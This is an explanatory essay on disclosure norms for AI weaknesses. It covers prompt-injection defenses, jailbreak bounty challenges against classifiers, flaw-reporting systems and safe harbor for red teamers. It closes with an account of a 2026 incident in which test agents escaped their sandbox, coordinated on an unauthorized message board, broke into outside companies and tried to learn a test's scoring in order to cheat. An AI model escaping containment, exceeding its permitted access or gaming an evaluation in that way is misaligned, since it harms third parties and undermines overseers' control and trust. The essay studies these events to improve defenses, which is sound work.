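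One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most popular answer. A small change to the picture can shift the votes only slightly, so a large majority is safe. If at least a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can overturn it. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns the share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Because the method estimates p from a sample, the guarantee carries a small chance of error.

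A change of 0.64 is tiny for a photograph. A 224 × 224 color picture consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Spread evenly across them, the permitted change is about 0.0017 per number, less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Adding more noise would raise σ but also make the picture harder to classify.

The proof covers only the kind of change being measured. It wouldn't cover most photographs shifted sideways by one pixel, or a knocked-over stop sign. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can hold for a model that mislabels a cat as a dog. For language models, there is no obvious equivalent of a small change, because a pupil may send the tutor any message and one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

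### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some researchers accept that attackers will deceive the model, so they try to limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design may keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable. The best-known example of this approach is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 and published the next year at SaTML, the conference that serves both communities.

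Suppose a user asks an inbox agent to summarize the latest email. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, summarizes it and displays the result. A second model reads the email but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every action. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices, the second model may write a strange summary, but the program has no step for sending anything.

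Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. No prompt injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text, so it costs more to run. It is better suited to tasks that the user can specify in advance than to open-ended requests such as "do whatever Anna's email asks."

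CaMeL's inventors showed that information can still leak indirectly. For example, if the number of times a program visits a web page depends on a private number, the page's owner can learn that number by counting visits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs are written in a version of Python, which makes it hard to prove how information flows through them, and recommends a simpler language. The labels can also be wrong from the start if somebody tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request.

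Narisetty and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly tested such designs with fixed attacks, as they did with the defenses that later failed. Narisetty's group ran an adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get past Progent did no better, at 2.6%. The group tried only one such attack, on a small model, so they call the result a single data point.

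Researchers can still reasonably expect more from these designs than from training a model to be suspicious. An attacker can't persuade ordinary software to ignore a rule, although the rule may be badly written. But these designs do little about jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text of the answer and the model takes no forbidden action.

### Paying people to break it

A company can test a defense against jailbreaks by inviting outsiders to attack it and paying those who succeed. Anthropic did this with constitutional classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block forbidden content. Anthropic writes down in plain language what is allowed and what isn't, has a model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

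In the first round, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all such questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one or got more than six answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

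However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a cheaper version whose refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of a model without classifiers. In a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The drop is large, but an automated test is a different kind of evidence from the 3,000 hours people spent attacking the prototype.

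In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected model for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally respond to attacks it saw. But a real attacker might have months and value success at far more than the prize.

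Anthropic's later system did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and that nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight questions in 1,700 hours of attacks. The researchers also counted serious weaknesses per query, which makes it easier to compare rounds with different amounts of effort. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to an early redesign. The redesign's rate was about half as high, but at the older system's rate testers would have found only about four, so finding two could easily have been luck.

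A footnote in the same paper shows how much the results of testing a defense depend on who attacks it. Nobody in the reward program found a fully universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since developed what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The attack works even if the attacker learns only whether the system blocked each message.

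What the company promised also matters. In June 2026, the US government ordered access to two Claude models suspended because of a jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and described this one as potentially narrow. Both statements can be true, but a government worried about a particular danger may not care whether the jailbreak also works on other questions.

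### Why weak claims get published

Researchers who invent a defense have little reason to break it, because they may then have no paper, whereas they can stop testing early and report a good score. The *SoK* on jailbreak robustness found that 20 of the 28 studies it surveyed measured jailbreaks by success rate alone, so a low rate is often enough to make a defense look strong. Reviewers have many papers to read in a few months, so they are unlikely to build an adaptive attack themselves.

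Researchers also keep most of the credit for a defense that somebody later breaks. The rebuttal is usually a separate paper, and conferences don't normally withdraw a paper because its defense failed. Citation counts include criticism, so every paper that breaks a defense adds to its total. Later papers also use well-known defenses for comparison, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* did with three that Nasr and colleagues had already broken. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a broken defense's reputation comes from such citations.

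It is hard to publish a paper about breaking a single defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that well-known tools were enough to break the defenses they studied, which is useful but offers reviewers little novelty. This may be why the best-known papers of this kind cover nine, 13 or 12 defenses and draw general lessons. Both communities publish papers like these. Athalye and colleagues published theirs at ICML, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defenses, lists *The Attacker Moves Second* as a USENIX Security paper.

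For 2026, NeurIPS asked authors to choose a contribution type, such as "Negative Results", and reviewers were to judge each paper by the guidelines for its type. A team that spent a year on a defense and then broke it could submit an explanation of why the idea fails, which might keep other teams from spending a year on the same idea. But the main contribution has to be "in understanding a negative result", and NeurIPS warned that it expected the bar to be high. A short report that one published defense fails against one new attack would probably still struggle to get accepted.

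Eykholt and colleagues think the incentives also discourage work on defenses. So many defenses have failed, they say, that reviewers often suspect a new one was poorly tested even when they have no evidence. The researchers who submitted it don't have time to run enough extra experiments before they must reply, so the paper is rejected and they lose interest in improving the defense. If that is right, a stricter standard of proof could leave users with fewer defenses as well as fewer false claims. It would help if reviewers accepted modest claims backed by an honest test, as in *RAISED*, and rejected ambitious ones that were poorly tested.

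### What imperfect defenses and shared tests are good for

Many machine learning researchers would reply that a defense can be worth having even if it can be broken. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) is a typical example. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, fixed attacks succeeded 33 times against an unprotected model and 11 times against one with several layers of protection. Adaptive attacks succeeded 72 times against the unprotected model and 48 times against the protected one. The defense was much weaker than it appeared in the fixed test, but it still stopped a third of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have worked. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though they broke every detector they tested.

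Defenses have also made attacks slower. Computer Weekly reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

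A defense that takes an expert six hours to break will deter a curious teenager but probably not a criminal gang. If an expert posts a working jailbreak online, everyone else can use it in seconds. The defense then protects people only if the model is hosted and its developer blocks the jailbreak quickly.

The other argument for machine learning practice is that shared benchmarks make results comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that equally robust systems can score differently because of how researchers ran or graded a test. It fixes the whole procedure, from the choice of attacks to the final report, to give later results a baseline. Adaptive tests are much less uniform. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one earlier adaptive attacker with reproducible public code, because most researchers withhold their code for fear of misuse. That attacker succeeded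 in two of 80 scenarios.

A developer can combine the two kinds of test. They can run a fixed benchmark on every new version of a model, because a version that fails against old attacks is not ready. Before claiming that a defense works, they can hire people to attack it with full knowledge of its design, and report how many attempts those people made and which tools they used. Kurakin and colleagues come close to a shared adaptive test by giving every attacker the same scenarios and the same number of attempts. Such a test would need a new attacker whenever a more capable model comes out, so its scores should include the date and the attacker's name.

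## Which norms suit frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers host some frontier models on their own servers, release others as open-weight models, and keep some in-house for research and testing. A rule about warning or waiting can work well in one of these situations and badly in another.

| Question | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model used only inside its developer |
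|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can the finder warn? | The developer, and companies that build on the model | The original developer and sites that offer the files, but few of the people running copies | Colleagues, and anyone outside whose systems the model has reached |
| Does a repair reach every copy? | Nearly | No | Yes, if the right people hear about the problem |
| Who outside can check? | Anyone with an account, if the terms of service allow it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only people the developer invites |
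| Whom does secrecy protect? | Users, while the developer works on a repair | Users who are about to update | Mainly the developer |

### Hosted models

The security community's duty to warn the owner before publishing suits a hosted model, because the finder knows which company owns it and that company's fix protects nearly every customer. Waiting a few weeks does the finder little harm, apart from the risk that somebody else publishes first. NeurIPS gives up much of the benefit of warning by deferring to each company's procedure.

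The rest of the security routine fits less well, because it depends on the company eventually removing the weakness. Musser and colleagues expect companies to leave AI systems with known weaknesses online more often than they would ordinary software. Customers then need to know which weaknesses remain, and a rule about whom to tell first doesn't provide that information.

Security researchers also expect an attacker, but there may not be one. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a face recognition system to identify the wearer, whether people wear them to avoid the system or because it is sunny. Similarly, no attacker made the programmer's agent skip 40 of its 50 tests, so the programmer has no obvious place to report the problem.

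The ML community's fixed benchmarks are useful for frontier models because a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone. A researcher who runs the same test every month may notice that a fix has stopped working. But a good score isn't evidence that a defense will survive an adaptive attack.

### One report for several developers

Several researchers have tried to extend coordinated disclosure to flaws that need no attacker. In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, in which developers would document more fully what a model is meant to do and an independent panel would settle disputes about reports. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for outsiders to report flaws, company programs that accept many kinds of flaws, and a shared channel to pass each report to everyone it affects.

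*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system along these lines. It defines a flaw much as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, but includes violations of safety policies as well as security policies. This paper about reporting appeared at ICML, a sign of how far the two communities have mixed.

They first examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd had seven fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the finder had already published or was about to, although people who handle reports said they needed this information to prioritize reports.

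FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material, even as evidence, can be a crime, so the system directs those reports to the proper authorities and doesn't forward them itself.

The programmer whose agent skipped its tests can answer no to the second question, and the form then omits the questions about attackers. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Developers had asked for more detail about which product people used, since someone might reach the same Claude model through Anthropic's website or through a coding tool such as Cursor.

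The programmer can download the finished report and send it personally, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases. If the report names a particular model, the system adds the organizations concerned to the list. It then sends the report by official email or directly into the recipients' software, and by default keeps no copy.

A shared reporting form would help most with an attack that works on several companies' models. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' AI tutors could fill in one form instead of five, which would speed up the slowest part of testing many models at once. But the researcher would still have to decide how long to wait for the companies, since they work at different speeds.

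OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, as did CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues report that several of the organizations they worked with have committed to receiving reports through the system. Neither advising on the design nor agreeing to receive reports commits a company to repairing anything, and nobody has yet measured whether reports sent this way lead to faster repairs.

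The paper acknowledges possible objections. Attackers would want reports about unrepaired flaws, and people could flood developers with false ones. Small developers may find it hard to handle reports in a format meant for software. Deciding what counts as a flaw also involves a judgment about how AI ought to behave. This last objection seems the hardest to answer. A company that trained its tutor to encourage pupils may not agree that generous praise is a flaw. A better form won't settle that disagreement, but Cattell's independent panel might if companies accepted its decisions.

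### Protection for people who test models

To test whether an AI tutor will help write cruel letters, a researcher has to ask it for some, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other work on the same model.

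They draw on informal discussions with colleagues to describe how this fear affects research. Some researchers choose milder problems than the ones they consider most important. Others share their findings only with close contacts, so the public learns of them late or not at all. Researchers also disagreed about which attackers to assume and whether to warn a company before publishing. Companies' responses to warnings varied greatly.

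The proposed safe harbor consists of two promises from companies. The legal promise is not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for it. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition covers only security flaws. The safe harbor would apply the same idea to research on anything a usage policy normally forbids, such as cruel letters.

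Companies can make these promises themselves, so the proposal doesn't depend on new legislation. In 2023, Musser and colleagues likewise saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI. But a company's promise is narrower than a law because it can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

The obvious objection is that people who want to misuse a model could call themselves researchers, and companies often can't tell from a prompt whether the claim is true. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching would mostly help people with the right connections, a problem that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues themselves criticize in companies' researcher access programs. Anyone could appeal, but only after being suspended.

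The legal promise seems easy to justify, because a company can still sue someone who acted in bad faith. The technical promise is harder to make without limits for research on topics such as biological weapons, where a company has good reason to stop a stranger before investigating. Two years after the proposal, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues still called safe harbors essential and warned that better reporting infrastructure does not remove researchers' questions about liability.

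### Open-weight models

The ML community's practice of publishing quickly suits open-weight models better, since nobody can reach everyone who has a copy. A short delay is reasonable when a new version is on the way, but a long one rarely is.

People who run these models also need to be able to test them. Musser and colleagues point out that attacks and protections that work on one version of a model may not work on a version that another organization has retrained. A school that has adapted the homework tutor to its own lessons can't tell from a notice about the original whether its copy has the same weakness, but it can check by running the researchers' test if they have published it.

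Overly optimistic claims about defenses do the most damage when people can download the model, because developers can't recall it. Adaptive attacks are therefore worth running before the release, even if they delay the paper. If a better test is run only afterwards, people will learn about any weakness it finds after they have already downloaded the model.

Defenders can benefit from open-weight models too. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, its staff tried to analyze the attacker's logs with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords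 in the logs from leaving the company.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The attacker turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company.

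Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which it published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent use an unauthorized message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop |
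| July 5–6 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, a program for storing software, and told its maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken in, without knowing whose they were |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, and it told Hugging Face |
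| July 21 | OpenAI announced its part in the incident |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a report |

The usual disclosure routine worked for JFrog because the faulty product had an owner who could repair it. OpenAI reported the first vulnerability a day after finding that agents had taken over the program. It later reported others and helped test the repairs.

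OpenAI had both found the agents' behavior and was the company that needed to know about it, so there was no outside vendor to notify. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Security responders had also seen signs of it in June, so a lack of suspicion among researchers doesn't fully explain the failure. For a model that stays inside its developer, a duty to warn would have to name a person whom staff must tell and who can stop a test.

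OpenAI also made a mistake that security researchers often find in defense papers. After the July 5 discovery, it blocked only the escape routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way out. A threat model for this test would have treated the agents as the attacker and listed what they could reach, even though no person wanted them to escape.

Hugging Face followed the security community's habits more closely, which was fortunate for its users. It detected and stopped the break-in before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. Three days after the intrusion ended, it announced what it knew, advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, and said it had told law enforcement. Users could protect themselves even though Hugging Face didn't yet know who the attacker was.

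OpenAI first announced the incident only a day after it had made the connection. OpenAI (2026) described the faulty software without naming it, and added the name Artifactory a week later. This is a sensible use of an embargo, because the public learned about the incident while JFrog was still repairing the software.

Many people wanted more information about the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed its exact date. Three days later, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed account that ran to 23 pages when a Fortune reporter printed it. OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that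 OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says it was internal. The difference affects which laws apply.

### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI invited three people to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

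OpenAI first said, in July, that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues corrected this explanation in their report, concluding that the models were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat more convincingly. A developer who believed the first explanation might have moved the solutions somewhere safer without addressing the models' main purpose.

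OpenAI's own research suggests that agents with apparently impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way around them. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A security team could repair every program involved without learning about this cause, and agents might do the same thing in the next test through a different program. So it is as useful here for ML researchers to study why models fail as it is for security researchers to study how the agents got out.

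OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it hadn't, except where they noted otherwise. One of the gaps they noted is how the main model was trained and used. They also couldn't run that model themselves.

Several subjects were also off limits, including OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans for preventing another. The investigators didn't examine the events in May or the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the early warnings didn't reach the right people, the question on which an outside check would have been most useful.

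Three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI didn't name another company whose service the agents had used to store files. It found no sign of harm there beyond one customer's account, so naming the company might have embarrassed it without helping anyone. Keeping the full transcripts private also makes sense, because they contain working attacks and other people's credentials. OpenAI removed a description of how the main model was trained to protect its intellectual property, and it is less clear that publishing this would harm the public.

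Before the report came out, METR had called for investigations with a wider scope and fuller access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and examine their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

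### System cards and security advisories

Developers usually describe a new model's abilities, testing and remaining risks in a document called a system card. It serves some of the same purposes as a security advisory, but covers a whole model.

| | System card | Security advisory |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Usually when the model is released | After someone finds a vulnerability |
| What it covers | The whole model | One problem in particular versions |
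| Usual evidence | Test results and risk assessments | A severity rating and often a CVE number |
| How a reader can use it | To decide whether and how to use the model | To install a repair or avoid the problem |

System cards suit the ML community's habits because readers can compare a model's scores with its predecessor's. They are less helpful to someone who has already built a product on the model and wants to know what has gone wrong since. An advisory provides that information, but it isn't designed for a weakness that comes from all the model's parameters and won't go away with the next update.

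A developer could combine the two by keeping each card up to date with a dated list of known flaws, the versions affected and what customers can do in the meantime. The card could also give the results of adaptive attacks on the model's defenses. Companies may be reluctant to publish flaws they can't fix, but their customers are already exposed to them.

Neither document would have helped much with the July incident. The main model hadn't been released, so it had no release-day card, and an advisory about Artifactory would cover only that program. OpenAI's August report is more like an accident investigation. It appeared five weeks after the first announcement, which seems reasonable for a full account as long as the people affected hear sooner.

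### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of these documents mandatory. Before releasing a new or modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. According to Brookings, the report must cover the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and describe the role outsiders played in those assessments. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that developers can include all this in a system card.

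A rule like this depends on someone noticing when a report is missing. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegation as a possible violation. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

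SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, blamed this on the governor's earlier veto of a broader bill.

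If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after it told the public. If the 15 days had started on May 26, when a team saw unauthorized internet access, the report would have been due on June 10, a month before the break-in. Nobody had been harmed in May, so a rule that requires reports only after harm would not have applied when a report could have been most useful.

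The public might not have seen such a report. People can't get incident reports through public records requests, and companies can redact trade secrets from what legislators and the governor see (CalMatters, 2025). The state will start publishing its own summary in 2027. Secrecy is defensible while a weakness remains unfixed, but unlike a researcher's embargo, the secrecy under SB 53 doesn't end when the developer fixes the problem.

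For models used only inside the company that developed them, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither research community requires this. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the timetable as every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The text of the law on Counsel Stack limits access to officials with a specific need to know. The summaries give someone outside the company a chance to ask questions, although the company still decides what its assessment covers.

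After the intrusion, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

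The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

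The exemption plainly covers an ordinary internal test. It is much less clear whether it still applies when agents escape the test. OpenAI never intended its agents to work in the real world, so it could argue that this wasn't real-world testing, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Wijk and colleagues estimate that Sol ran about 5% of the agents involved and that the internal model ran nearly all the rest. On a narrow reading, the Act's reporting duty might apply only to Sol's share of the attack. That would make little sense to Hugging Face's users, who faced the same risk from both models.
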